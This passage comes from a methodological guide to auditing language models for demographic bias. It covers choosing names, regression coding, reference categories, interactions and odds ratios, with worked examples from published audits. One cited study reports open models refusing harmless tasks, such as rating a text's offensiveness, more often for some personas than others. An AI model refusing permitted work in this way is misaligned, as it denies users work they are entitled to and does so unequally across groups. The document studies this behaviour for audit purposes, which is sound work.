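A model might respond to the social class a name suggests as well as to the race. Bertrand and Mullainathan examined the link between names and social class using birth records that included the mother's education. The table shows the percentage of babies whose mothers had finished high school.

| Group | Babies with names from the experiment | All babies in the group |
|---|---|---|
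| White girls | 91.7% | 83.9% |
| Black girls | 61.0% | 70.2% |
| White boys | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Black boys | 66.7% | 68.9% |

The gap between White and Black babies was 13.7 points among all girls and 30.7 points among girls with the experiment's names. The most distinctive names therefore exaggerated the class difference between the two groups.

Bertrand and Mullainathan argue that class nevertheless does not explain their result. If employers were reacting to class, names more common among children of educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each race and gender, but the correlation was negative in all four groups. Among the Black women's names, Aisha had the highest share of educated mothers (77.2%) and the lowest callback rate (2.2%), while Latonya had the lowest share (31.3%) and a callback rate of 9.1%. If the names mainly suggested poverty, a better address should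 also have offset some of the disadvantage, but it helped Black applicants no more than White ones. These tests are fairly weak, because each group had only nine names and employers may misjudge which names are middle-class.

Simonsohn (2016), in *Greg vs. Jamal*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, argues that the social class a name suggests could affect callbacks. He discusses a later experiment by Deming and colleagues, who sent employers 10,484 applications and found no disadvantage for minority names. Applications with White names received callbacks 0.4 percentage points less often than those with Black and Hispanic names combined, a difference small enough to be chance. The Black names in that experiment included Malik, Darius and Andre, which Simonsohn thought suggested a higher class than Rasheed, Leroy and Jamal from the 2004 list. When 202 online respondents each compared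 a Black name from one experiment with a Black name from the other, their answers strongly supported this impression. Another 201 respondents recognised the newer names as Black somewhat less often than the older ones, but still far more often than the control names.

Simonsohn calls the conclusion tentative for several reasons. Because of a computer error, Deming's team could not tell Black applications from Hispanic ones, so employers might have favoured Hispanic names and disfavoured Black ones without the data showing it. At least three other experiments had replicated the 2004 result. The respondents also never compared Black names with White ones, because Simonsohn expected they would be unwilling to say White names sounded higher-class.

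Later research supports part of each position. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) defends such names with data from another audit. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) bases its conclusion on five studies. Because a name that is a good cue for race can also suggest class, an auditor should compare the perceived class of the names before using them. Simonsohn recommends either choosing names that differ only in race or varying class separately from race.

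### Age and popularity

Names also suggest age. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age, and that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black. Comparing White and Black names may therefore also mean comparing older people with younger ones. Birth records are not enough to prevent this, because people's age guesses poorly matched the names' true average birth years. Stating the same age in every prompt is a simple precaution.

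In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) measured the effects of several signals at once in five small open models from 2024. They gave each model 30 sentences with a blank, such as one about a person who had just celebrated a 45th birthday, and asked which of two first names fitted better. The names were among the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s or the 2010s. Half of the pairs differed only in decade, and the other half only in gender. This produced 300,000 answers.

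The regression estimated the log-odds that the model would choose the second name. The table shows, for each characteristic, how these log-odds changed when a name with it moved from first place to second.

| Model | Male | From the 1980s | Popular | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | −0.44 | +0.64 | +0.58 | +0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.49 | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Llama (Meta) | −0.25 | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
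| Gemma 2 (Google) | −0.58 | +0.34 | +0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | −0.79 | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.11 |

Gender had the largest effect in four of the five models. For Mistral's model, putting a man's name in second place cut the odds that the model chose that place by more than half. The effect of race was small, and two models were slightly less likely to choose White names, although Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that all five models preferred them. Their design was a weak test of race, because they deliberately varied gender and decade but left race to chance, and lists of the most popular names probably contain few distinctively Black ones.

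Some sentences were about retirement savings or a 20th school reunion, where an older name makes sense, so the preference for names from the 1980s is not clear evidence of bias either. But the results show that a name's age and popularity can affect a model's choice as much as its racial associations, or more. An auditor should therefore match the groups' names on those two traits. The order of the names mattered even more, since the odds of choosing the first name rather than the second ranged from 2.5 to 22.

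Popularity seems to have mattered less to human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no systematic tendency for more common names to receive more callbacks.

### Foreignness, surnames and tokens

Names chosen only for how strongly they signal race can also strongly signal something else. An and colleagues' list of White women includes Svetlana, which suggests a Russian or Ukrainian background. Many Asian, Hispanic and Arab names also suggest that a person was born abroad, so a model's outputs might reflect doubts about the person's English or right to work. The auditor can give everyone the same citizenship and schooling, or add a group of White immigrants. If the model treats Svetlana like the Asian names and unlike Emily, foreignness is a likely explanation.

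Surnames can also introduce differences. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave their White applicants surnames such as Murphy, O'Brien and Sullivan, many of them Irish, and their Black applicants surnames such as Jackson, Washington and Williams, so they measured the effect of a full name. Using the same surnames for both groups would isolate the effect of the first name but weaken the signal of race. Auditors who combine first names and surnames at random should also check that they haven't created a celebrity's name.

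Names may also differ in how many tokens they contain, a difference that affects only language models. A model may process a common name as a single token but split a rare one into several, and distinctively Black names are often rarer in its training text. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023), by An and Rudinger, examines token count as a source of bias separate from demographics. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the names their models preferred had neither more nor fewer tokens than average, but popular names probably vary little in token count. If the model's tokeniser is public, the auditor can count the tokens in each name and either match the groups on that count or add it to the regression.

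### Checking the names

The audited model's associations matter more than those of human raters. In separate requests, the auditor can ask the model which race and gender it associates with each name, and replace any name whose answer differs from the intended race or gender. A correct answer shows that the model can infer race and gender from the name, but not that the name influences its decisions. If the model refuses to answer, human ratings are the best substitute.

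Each group needs several names, because results can vary widely between names in the same group. In the 2004 experiment, Emily had a callback rate of 8.3% and Ebony 10.5%. An audit with only these two names would have found an advantage for Black women, although White women did better across all nine names per group. Much of this variation may be due to chance, since each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés.

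Leaving out each name in turn and recalculating the callback gap shows how much the result depends on any one name. With every name counted equally, the gap between White and Black women is 3.7 percentage points, and it stays between 3.1 and 4.2 points whichever name is left out. The men's gap is less stable. It is 2.9 points with all names included but falls to 2.0 without Brad, which had a callback rate of 15.9%. The direction of both gaps stays the same whichever name is left out.

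### Names between the extremes

Audits usually compare names that almost everyone recognises as Black or as White. Such audits cannot show what happens to people with less distinctive names. Libgober and Dasgupta tested this by emailing 899 Florida lawyers to ask for legal help, using six women's and six men's names that ranged from very likely White to very likely Black. Online raters judged the race of each name, and the share who said "Black" became its race level, x.

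The researchers wanted to know how much of the full gap between the extremes would appear at each level. They modelled this share as

g(x) = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

If γ is 1, the effect grows in proportion to x, so a name that 60% of people think is Black has 60% of the full effect. If γ is 2, the same name has 69% of the effect, and a name that 90% of people think is Black has 99%. Small hints of race would then matter a lot, and most people would experience nearly the full gap. If γ is 0.5, these two names have 55% and 75% of the effect, and the gap is concentrated among people with the most distinctive names.

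The experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reply rates between the two extremes ran from −41 to +72 percentage points. Sample size is much less of an obstacle with a language model, which can answer thousands of requests. But an audit of this kind should still use several names at each level. Libgober and Dasgupta used only one name per gender at each level, so an unusual reaction to one name could look like an effect of its race level.

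### How many prompts each group should have

The name ratio describes how common a name is in the population, but it does not determine how many prompts each group should have in the audit. A Black name should have a high ratio whether Black applicants make up half of the prompts or a tenth.

It is usually best to compare groups using equal numbers of prompts. Suppose an audit has 1,000 independent prompts and two groups with similar approval rates. Dividing the prompts 60 to 13, in proportion to the population, makes the standard error of the gap in approval rates about 31% larger than giving each group 500.

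Population weights are useful for estimating overall results, such as the share of all applicants a model would approve. The auditor can still run a balanced test, then weight each group's result by the group's share of expected applicants, which may be very different from its share of the national population. The auditor also has to choose how to weight names within a group. Equal weights give the average result across the names on the list, while weights based on frequency give the average across people who have those names.

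The weights also matter when an audit compares each group with an overall average, as An and colleagues did. In their test of Llama 2 13B on seven job roles, the acceptance rates were 34.9% for White names, 33.3% for Black names and 32.1% for Hispanic names. With equal weights, Black names were 0.2 points below the average. If the pool had 60 White, 13 Black and 19 Hispanic applicants, the average would be closer to the White rate, and Black names would be 0.8 points below the average. The gap between White and Black names is 1.6 points in both cases, so a direct comparison between groups is easier to interpret.

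## Coding the regression and choosing the reference category

After collecting the answers, the auditor must turn entries such as "Hispanic" or "non-binary" into dummy variables. The coding determines which comparisons appear in the results.

### A model with race, gender and age

Tamkin and colleagues used all three attributes in their audit of Claude 2.0. Leaving aside the differences between decisions for a moment, their model is

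log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ Black + b₂ Asian + b₃ Hispanic + b₄ Native American + b₅ woman + b₆ non-binary + b₇ z

Race has five categories but is coded with four dummy variables, because White people are the reference category and don't get one. If they did, the five dummies would add up to 1 in every row. Raising the intercept by any amount and lowering all five race coefficients by the same amount would then leave the fit unchanged, so the coefficients would have no unique values.

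Age enters the regression as a *z-score*, z = (age − 60)/25.8, where 60 is the average age in the prompts and 25.8 is the standard deviation. The coefficient b₇ is therefore the change in log-odds for every 25.8 extra years, and multiplying it by 0.39 gives the change per decade.

The intercept b₀ is the log-odds of "yes" for the reference profile, a 60-year-old White man, for whom every other term is zero. The coefficient b₁ is the difference in log-odds between a Black person and a White person of the same gender and age. This model assumes that the racial gap is the same at every age and for every gender, so b₁ applies equally to 30-year-old women and 60-year-old men. For an 80-year-old Black woman, the log-odds are b₀ + b₁ + b₅ + 0.77b₇.

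Tamkin and colleagues chose White and male as reference categories because these groups have historically been privileged. They chose 60 as the reference age for statistical convenience, because its z-score is zero. Age has a single slope, so the table doesn't omit an age group the way it omits White people.

### Letting the gap vary between decisions

The 9,450 prompts came from only 70 decisions, and some decisions are easier to approve than others. Tamkin and colleagues therefore fitted a *mixed model*, which combines coefficients shared by all decisions (fixed effects) with adjustments for each decision (random effects):

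y = Xβ + Zu + ε

In this equation, y is the list of 9,450 log-odds, X holds the demographic columns, and β holds the coefficients b₀ to b₇. Each decision has its own adjustment to the intercept and to every demographic coefficient. These adjustments are in u, Z links each prompt to the adjustments for its decision, and ε is the remaining error. If the overall coefficient for Black people is b₁ and the adjustment for parole decisions is −0.1, the racial gap in parole decisions is b₁ − 0.1. The model treats the 70 adjustments to b₁ as a sample from a larger set with an average of zero, so b₁ estimates the average gap over decisions of this kind.

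The team called each coefficient a "discrimination score". A score of +1.0 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

When the prompts explicitly stated race and gender, Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men and every other racial group over White people, and it disfavoured people over 60. When the prompts used names to imply race and gender, those effects were much smaller, and the coefficient for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Weak cues may explain part of this drop, because human raters identified the intended race for only 58% of the Black names but for all of the White and Asian names. The model dates from 2023, but Havinga's 2026 rerun of the same prompts on six newer models mostly found effects in the same directions.

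In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) adapted the 70 decisions for a study with the Dutch employment agency UWV. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. They chose a 65-year-old European-American man as the reference profile so that readers could compare the results with earlier research. They used beta regression, which models outcomes between 0 and 1 and also has coefficients in log-odds.

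For GPT-4o and English prompts with stated attributes, the intercept was 2.022, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88 for the reference profile in a typical decision. The coefficients were +0.327 for African-Americans, +0.107 for women and +0.235 for 25-year-olds. Adding these to the intercept gives 2.691, or a probability of 0.94 for a 25-year-old African-American woman.

Huijzer and Chen coded age as dummy variables instead of fitting a single slope. The coefficient for 45-year-olds was only +0.045 relative to 65-year-olds, so most of the advantage of being younger appeared between 45 and 25. A single slope would have spread that advantage evenly over the two 20-year steps. Dummy variables can reveal uneven effects like this one, but they require more coefficients, eight for the nine ages in the original prompts.

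### Changing the reference category

As with the 2004 callbacks, changing the reference category changes the coefficients but not the regression's predictions. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a study of refusals, shows how this works with more than two groups. The researchers gave harmless tasks, such as judging how offensive a text was, to 16 open models, most of them from 2024 or earlier. In each prompt, they asked how a certain kind of person, or *persona*, would answer, and they recorded whether the model refused. The 15 personas covered race, gender, religion and disability, and each mentioned only one of these attributes.

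The researchers' logistic regression had terms for the persona, task, wording and model. They used the first category of each variable as its reference, which for personas happened to be "atheist". The table shows nine of the personas. The second column gives the published coefficients, and the other two numeric columns are calculated from them by subtraction.

| Persona | Compared with atheist | Compared with White | Compared within its own attribute |
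|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +2.62 | +0.44 | +0.44 (White) |
| White | +2.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian | +0.89 | −1.29 | −1.29 (White) |
| Muslim | +1.31 | −0.87 | +0.87 (Christian) |
| Christian | +0.44 | −1.74 | 0 |
| Atheist | 0 | −2.18 | −0.44 (Christian) |
| Transgender woman | +1.37 | −0.81 | +1.43 (man) |
| Woman | +0.01 | −2.17 | +0.07 (man) |
| Man | −0.06 | −2.24 | 0 |

Changing the reference category from atheist to White subtracts 2.18 from every persona coefficient and adds 2.18 to the intercept. If the log-odds of refusal in some task are −4 for an atheist persona (a probability of 1.8%), they are −4 + 2.62 = −1.38 for a Black persona (20%). With White as the reference, the intercept is −4 + 2.18 = −1.82, and adding the new Black coefficient of 0.44 gives −1.38 again.

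Changing the reference category changes the significance tests for individual coefficients, because each test then compares a different pair of personas. "Woman" was the only persona in the published table whose coefficient was not statistically significant. With White as the reference, its coefficient would be −2.17 and almost certainly significant, although the model's refusal rate for women would be the same. A joint test of whether the persona matters at all gives the same result with any reference.

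These equivalences are exact only for an unregularised regression. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a regularised one, which pulls coefficients towards zero. Refitting it with White as the reference would pull a different set of differences towards zero and slightly alter the predictions. Subtracting the published coefficients avoids these changes.

### One reference for several attributes

The coefficient of +2.62 for Black personas compares a prompt that mentions a race with one that mentions a lack of religion, so it doesn't isolate the effect of race. The two prompts could describe the same person, because the "Black person" has no stated religion and the atheist has no stated race. The coefficient for White personas is almost as large, at 0.44 lower.

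The comparison between "man" and "atheist" has the same fault. Readers can interpret the coefficients by comparing personas within an attribute, as in the last column of the table. Transgender women drew more refusals than men, while women and men were nearly level. Muslim personas drew more refusals than Christian personas but fewer than White personas, so the sign of their coefficient depends on the reference category.

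An auditor can avoid the problem by giving each attribute its own reference. This happens automatically when every prompt states a race, a gender and an age, as in the 70 decisions. When each prompt mentions only one attribute, the auditor can fit a separate regression for each attribute or report only the differences within each one.

### The standard error of a new comparison

Subtraction gives the new coefficient but not its standard error. The variance of a difference, which is its standard error squared, is

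Var(bᵢ − bⱼ) = Var(bᵢ) + Var(bⱼ) − 2 Cov(bᵢ, bⱼ)

The last term is the *covariance*, which measures how much the errors in the two estimates move together. It matters because both coefficients compare a group with the same reference. If the reference group's approval rate happens to be too low in the sample, both coefficients are too high. Subtracting one from the other cancels this shared error.

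Firth (1998), in *QV Calculator*, gives a worked example from data on damage to five types of ship, with type 1 as the reference. The coefficient for type 3 is −0.687, with a standard error of 0.427, and the coefficient for type 5 is +0.326, with a standard error of 0.307. Neither differs significantly from type 1. The difference between them is 1.013, and its variance is

0.0941 + 0.1824 − 2 × 0.0412 = 0.1941

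The standard error of the difference is 0.441, the square root of its variance, so the difference is 2.30 standard errors from zero and significant at the usual 5% level. A reader who had only the two published standard errors and ignored the covariance would calculate a standard error of 0.526, which would put the difference 1.93 standard errors from zero, just short of significance. Two groups can therefore differ clearly from each other even if neither differs clearly from the reference.

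An auditor with the data can compare two non-reference groups in the software or refit the model with one of them as the reference. Readers without the data need the covariances between coefficients, which few papers print. Firth recommends publishing a *quasi-variance* for every group, including the reference, so that the sum of any two approximates the variance of their difference. For types 3 and 5, the quasi-variances are 0.140 and 0.054, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.440. *Quasi-variances* (Firth, 2004) extends the method to a wide class of models, including logistic regression.

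### Which reference to choose

Since every choice gives the same predictions, the best reference is the one that puts the comparisons of interest in the table.

| Reference | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Historically privileged group | Shows directly whether other groups fare worse, and matches many earlier audits | Treats one group as the norm |
| Largest group | Gives the most precise comparisons when group sizes differ | Offers no gain when groups are equal in size |
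| No-cue prompt | Provides a control condition | Mixes the effect of a group with the effect of mentioning the attribute |
| Grand mean | Gives every group a coefficient | Shifts when the auditor adds or drops a group |
| None (all pairs) | Gives every comparison its own standard error | Produces 10 comparisons for five groups and 105 for fifteen |

White men are the conventional reference category well beyond AI research. In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) examined regression tables in two leading social science journals. The reference group was White, or included White people, in 92% of the 132 tables with a race variable, and male in 76% of the 230 tables with a gender variable.

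They object that using a dominant group as the reference category presents that group as normal and everyone else as a deviation. To show that such framing matters, they cite an experiment in which the sentence "girls are as good as boys at math" increased gender stereotyping. They also point out that the convention makes results about disadvantaged groups harder to find. For example, a table with White as the reference has no standard error for the difference between Black and Hispanic people.

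The replies to this objection are partly convincing. Auditors often want to know whether a model treats disadvantaged groups worse than privileged ones, and using White men as the reference category measures that difference directly. A shared convention also makes audits easier to compare. The stereotyping experiment tested a sentence rather than a regression table, so its relevance here is an inference.

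The choice of reference category can affect how people read an audit. With White people as the reference, the Claude 2.0 results had a positive coefficient for each of four other racial groups, which looks like four cases of favouritism. If the table had compared each group with the average, the most obvious result might have been one negative coefficient, for White people.

The privileged group also depends on the country. In Dutch prompts with stated attributes, GPT-3.5's coefficients relative to European-Americans were −0.192 for Turkish people and −0.132 for Dutch people, a difference of only −0.060. The difference between Moroccans and Dutch people was +0.139, in the Moroccans' favour. These comparisons with Dutch people are more useful to a Dutch agency than the ones with European-Americans.

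Johfre and Freese recommend using a dominant group as the reference only when there is a good theoretical reason. If the study has a control group, they recommend using that, and for a quantity such as age, the lowest category. For race and gender, where no category is a natural baseline, they suggest the group with the lowest predicted outcome, because the other groups' coefficients are then positive, which makes them easier to read.

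Using the lowest group as the reference suits language-model audits poorly. The lowest group may differ from one model to the next, which would make coefficients hard to compare across models. It may also be lowest partly by chance, in which case testing every other group against it will exaggerate the differences. An auditor should choose the reference before seeing the results and name it in every table. Johfre and Freese found no named reference in half of the race tables and 79% of the gender tables they examined. Legal tests have their own comparison groups, which the next section covers.

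#### The no-cue prompt as reference

A prompt without a demographic cue is the closest thing to a control group, but coefficients measured against it are easy to misread. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés bearing Black, Hispanic and White names with nameless copies. For two well-qualified résumés, one of the Claude models rated the versions with names from all three groups significantly above the nameless version. For an underqualified résumé, a Gemini model rated all three below the nameless version. In a regression table, such results would give every group a coefficient with the same sign, even if the model treated the groups identically.

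For another résumé, a ChatGPT model rated only the Black names significantly above the control. The effect for White names may have fallen just short of significance, so only a direct test of the difference between Black and White names can show whether the model favoured one over the other.

If a no-cue prompt omits only one attribute, the regression can include the omission as an extra level of that variable. For example, "race not stated" can be a sixth level of race, crossed with every gender and age. A prompt that states nothing about the person cannot be crossed this way and needs a separate column.

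#### The grand mean as reference

*Sum coding* compares each group with the average of all the groups instead of with a reference group. With three races, the auditor still uses two columns, with values of 1 and 0 for Black people, 0 and 1 for Asian people, and −1 and −1 for White people. The intercept becomes the average of the three groups' log-odds, and each coefficient is the difference between one group's log-odds and that average. The difference for White people is minus the sum of the two coefficients.

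For the race personas in the refusal study, the average of the three coefficients is 1.90. Black personas are 0.72 above it, White personas 0.28 above it and Asian personas 1.01 below it. The gap between Black and White personas is still 0.44. With only two groups, sum coding makes each coefficient half the size of the gap. In the 2004 callback data, the difference of 0.438 between Black and White names would become −0.219 and +0.219, and a careless reader could mistake 0.219 for the full effect.

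This average counts every group equally. Some software instead weights groups by size, which pulls the coefficients of large groups towards zero. *Binary contrasts for unordered polytomous regressors* (Freese and Johfre, 2022) illustrates this with an American survey in which people rated their social standing on a 10-point scale. White respondents were 0.083 points above the overall mean but 0.252 points above the mean for everyone else, because about two-thirds of the sample was White.

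Freese and Johfre propose comparing each group with all the others combined, which they call a *binary contrast*. It equals the weighted coefficient divided by 1 − p, where p is the group's share of the sample. The choice of comparison can change a result considerably. The odds of reporting high status were 56% higher for Black respondents than for Latino respondents, but only 14% higher than for all non-Black respondents. Freese and Johfre add that experiments may not need weights. An audit with assigned cues is an experiment, and its group sizes reflect the auditor's design rather than any population.

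### Very small reference groups

If an attribute is the only variable in the model, the variance of a group's coefficient is the variance of that group's log-odds plus the variance of the reference group's log-odds. A small reference group therefore makes every coefficient imprecise.

Suppose an audit of real applicants has 1,000 files from each of four groups and 40 from a fifth, and the model approves half of each group. The variance of the log-odds for a group with n files and approval rate p is 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 0.004 for the large groups and 0.1 for the small one. With a large group as the reference, the coefficients for the other large groups have a standard error of √0.008, or 0.09. With the small group as the reference, the coefficients for the large groups have a standard error of √0.104, or 0.32. Gaps between the large groups would still be easy to detect, but the regression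 table would not show them because each coefficient compares a group only with the reference.

An auditor who assigns the cues can make the groups the same size. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues came close in one task, with 1,937 to 2,121 prompts per persona. If the main purpose is to compare several groups with a no-cue control, the control should be larger than any one group. With k groups, the most efficient control has about √k times as many independent prompts as each group, or twice as many for four groups.

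A group whose outcomes barely vary also makes a poor reference. In the refusal study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B refused none of the prompts. Its coefficient against Llama 2 13B was −19.34, one of the two largest in the table, but it was not statistically significant. If Qwen had been the reference, Llama's coefficient would have been +19.34, and the other models' coefficients would have been similarly unreliable. The cause is separation, which a later section explains.

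### Attributes that interact

The models so far assume that the effect of race is the same for men and women. An *interaction* drops this assumption by adding a column that is 1 only for people in both groups:

y = b₀ + b₁ Black + b₂ woman + b₃ (Black × woman)

The coefficient b₃ is the amount by which the racial gap among women differs from the racial gap among men. Tamkin and colleagues did not include interactions between demographic attributes and listed this as a limitation.

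An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, show what such a model can miss. This team, which is not the one that audited hiring emails, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They assigned names at random to signal Black women, White women, Black men and White men in equal numbers, and coded the groups in three ways:

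- One dummy for anyone who was a woman or Black had a coefficient of +0.099 against White men.
- Separate dummies for gender and race had coefficients of +0.452 for women and −0.074 for Black applicants.
- A dummy for each group except White men had coefficients of +0.379 for Black women, +0.223 for White women and −0.303 for Black men.

The small racial coefficient of −0.074 averages two opposite gaps. Black men scored 0.303 points below White men, but Black women scored 0.379 − 0.223 = 0.156 points above White women. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 0.156 + 0.303 = 0.459 points, which is larger than any other effect in the study. The single "woman or Black" dummy loses even more information, because it combines White women and Black women, who scored above White men, with Black men, who scored below them.

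An interaction also changes the meaning of the other coefficients. In the equation above, b₁ is the racial gap among men only, because men are the reference category for gender. The coefficient for Black is −0.303 when White men are the reference profile and +0.156 when White women are. The predicted scores are identical in both cases, but it would be wrong to read either coefficient as "the effect of race." Sum coding avoids this problem in a balanced design, because the race coefficient then describes the average gap across genders.

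The same applies to age. If the model of the 70 decisions included an interaction between race and age, b₁ would be the racial gap at age 60, and centring age at 40 instead would change b₁. A reference age chosen for convenience would then affect the main result.

The final version of the résumé study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, added four models from 2024. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to the researchers' summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025). In a separate simulation of résumé screening, Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025) also found that some systems discriminated against Black men in particular.

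### Interactions depend on the scale

Two effects that add up in log-odds do not add up in percentage points. Suppose being a woman and being Black each add 0.4 to the log-odds of approval, with no interaction. The table shows the resulting approval rates from three starting points.

| Neither effect | One effect | Both effects | Sum of the two separate gains | Actual gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
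| 10% | 14.2% | 19.8% | 8.4 points | 9.8 points |
| 50% | 59.9% | 69.0% | 19.7 points | 19.0 points |
| 90% | 93.1% | 95.2% | 6.1 points | 5.2 points |

From a base of 90%, the combined gain is about 0.9 percentage points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. An auditor working in percentage points would report a negative interaction, as if Black women missed out on part of the advantage. From a base of 10%, the same coefficients would produce a positive interaction of 1.4 points. The log-odds model has no interaction in either case, so an audit that reports an interaction, or the lack of one, should name the scale and preferably give results on both scales.

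The pattern in the résumé study does not depend on the scale in this way. An, Huang and colleagues also calculated the chance of scoring at least 80, which about 35% of applicants did. Compared with White men, the chance was 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 points higher for White women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. Black applicants were again behind White applicants among men and ahead among women. Converting these rates to log-odds would change the size of both racial gaps but could not reverse either, so some interaction would remain.

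The evidence is stronger for the disadvantage of Black men against White men, which was highly significant, than for the advantage of Black women over White women. The women's difference was only 0.156 points in score and 0.3 percentage points in the chance of reaching 80. The published coefficients compare each group with White men, so they don't include a standard error for the difference between Black and White women.

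## Reading odds ratios, percentage points and selection ratios

The choice of scale affects simple gaps as well as interactions. In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names over Black ones. That result can be reported as an odds ratio of 2.15 or 1.30, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or a selection ratio of 0.98, all from the same 24,024 matched pairs of résumés.

### Four measures from one table

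GPT-3.5-turbo's output was "yes" for 91% of candidates. That rate and the two counts of discordant pairs are enough to reconstruct the full table, though the two counts of agreeing pairs are approximate because 91% is rounded.

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | about 21,164 | 953 |
| White name: no | 443 | about 1,464 |

White names received about 22,117 yeses, or 92.1%, and Black names about 21,607, or 89.9%. The four measures follow from these numbers:

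- The percentage-point gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points.
- The selection ratio is 0.899/0.921, or 0.98.
- The *pooled odds ratio* ignores the pairing and compares the two groups' overall odds: (22,117/1,907)/(21,607/2,417) = 11.60/8.94 = 1.30. A logistic regression with race as its only variable and Black as the reference category would give the same figure, as a coefficient of 0.26.
- The *matched-pair odds ratio* uses only the discordant pairs: 953/443 = 2.15.

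The last formula comes from a regression in which every pair has its own intercept aᵢ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + b × White

Write o for the odds of a yes for the Black name in some pair, and θ = e^b for the odds ratio, so that the odds for the White name are θo. If the two answers are independent apart from what the pair has in common, then

P(only the White name gets a yes) = θo / ((1 + θo)(1 + o))

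P(only the Black name gets a yes) = o / ((1 + θo)(1 + o))

Dividing the first by the second gives θ because the pair's own odds cancel. The ratio of the two discordant counts therefore estimates θ regardless of how easy or hard the individual applications are. Gao and colleagues set the model to always choose its most probable answer, so most of the random variation in their data comes from which names they drew.

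Software for *conditional logistic regression* does this calculation. An auditor who instead uses ordinary logistic regression with a dummy variable for each pair will get 2.15², or 4.63, because two answers are too few to estimate each pair's intercept properly.

### Why the two odds ratios differ

The odds ratios with and without the adjustment differ because odds ratios do not average the way rates do, a property called *non-collapsibility*. In many studies, a coefficient that changes after an adjustment is a sign of *confounding*, meaning that the groups differed in something else that affected the outcome. Confounding cannot be the reason here, since both names in a pair had the same résumé and applied for the same job.

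Suppose an employer has two kinds of job, and each group sends half of its applications to each kind.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective jobs | 50% | 20% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| Less selective jobs | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 4.00 |
| All jobs | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 3.45 |

The percentage-point gap is the same in every row, but the odds ratio for all jobs combined is lower than for either kind of job. The more the cases differ in difficulty, the more the pooled odds ratio shrinks towards 1.

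The cases in the GPT-3.5-turbo data evidently differed a great deal. The counts could arise if 85.4% of the pairs would receive a yes under almost any name and 3.4% would receive a no. In the other 11.2%, the model would say yes to 59.5% of White names and 40.5% of Black names, an odds ratio of 2.15. These proportions reproduce the 953 and 443 discordant pairs, the overall rates of 92.1% and 89.9%, and the pooled odds ratio of 1.30. Other mixtures would also fit, but in all of them the name matters much more in some applications than in the pool as a whole.

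Both odds ratios are correct, but they measure different things. The matched-pair ratio measures how changing the name shifts the odds of a callback for a given application. The pooled ratio compares the odds for all applications with White names to the odds for all those with Black names. Neither means that applications with White names were "2.15 times as likely" to get a callback, which is impossible when applications with Black names already get one 90% of the time.

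The matched-pair odds ratio also does not measure how often changing the name changes the output. It would be 2.0 even if only three of 24,024 pairs were discordant, two favouring the White name and one favouring the Black name. An auditor who reports it should therefore also report both discordant counts and the total number of pairs.

### The same gap at different approval rates

The same gap in percentage points gives an odds ratio further from 1 when approval is very common or very rare. The table shows a two-point gap at four average approval rates.

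| Average rate | Rates of the two groups | Odds ratio | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% and 4% | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 51% and 49% | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 91% | 92% and 90% | 1.28 | 0.98 |
| 97% | 98% and 96% | 2.04 | 0.98 |

For a small change, the gap in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times the change in log-odds. This multiplier is 0.25 at a rate of 50% but only 0.082 at 91%. A gap of two percentage points therefore corresponds to a log-odds change of 0.02/0.25 = 0.08 at 50% and 0.02/0.082 = 0.24 at 91%. Exponentiating these gives odds ratios of 1.08 and 1.28.

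A comparison of selection ratios can reverse depending on whether the auditor counts callbacks or rejections. The employers in the 2004 experiment look far worse than GPT-3.5-turbo on callbacks. Black names received 33% fewer callbacks than White names from the employers (6.45% against 9.65%) and 2% fewer from the model. But the model looks worse on rejections, because it rejected Black names 27% more often than White names (10.1% against 7.9%), while the employers rejected them only 4% more often (93.6% against 90.4%). The odds ratio for rejection, comparing Black names with White names, is 1.55 for the employers and 1.30 for the model, and counting callbacks instead only inverts it.

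This symmetry is one argument for log-odds. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* gives another, that equal gaps in percentage points are not equally important. A five-point rise may hardly matter from 50%, but it doubles a rate of 5% and is impossible above 95%. But percentage points convert directly into numbers of people. A gap of 2.12 points means about 21 fewer callbacks for every 1,000 Black applicants. An audit should always report both groups' rates, because readers can calculate every pooled measure from them.

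### Average marginal effects

A coefficient in log-odds has no single equivalent in percentage points, because the conversion depends on each case's starting probability. The *average marginal effect* (AME) solves this by converting the coefficient separately for every case and averaging the results. For a dummy variable such as Black, the auditor takes the fitted model and

1. sets Black to 0 in every row, leaves all other variables as they are, and calculates the predicted probabilities;
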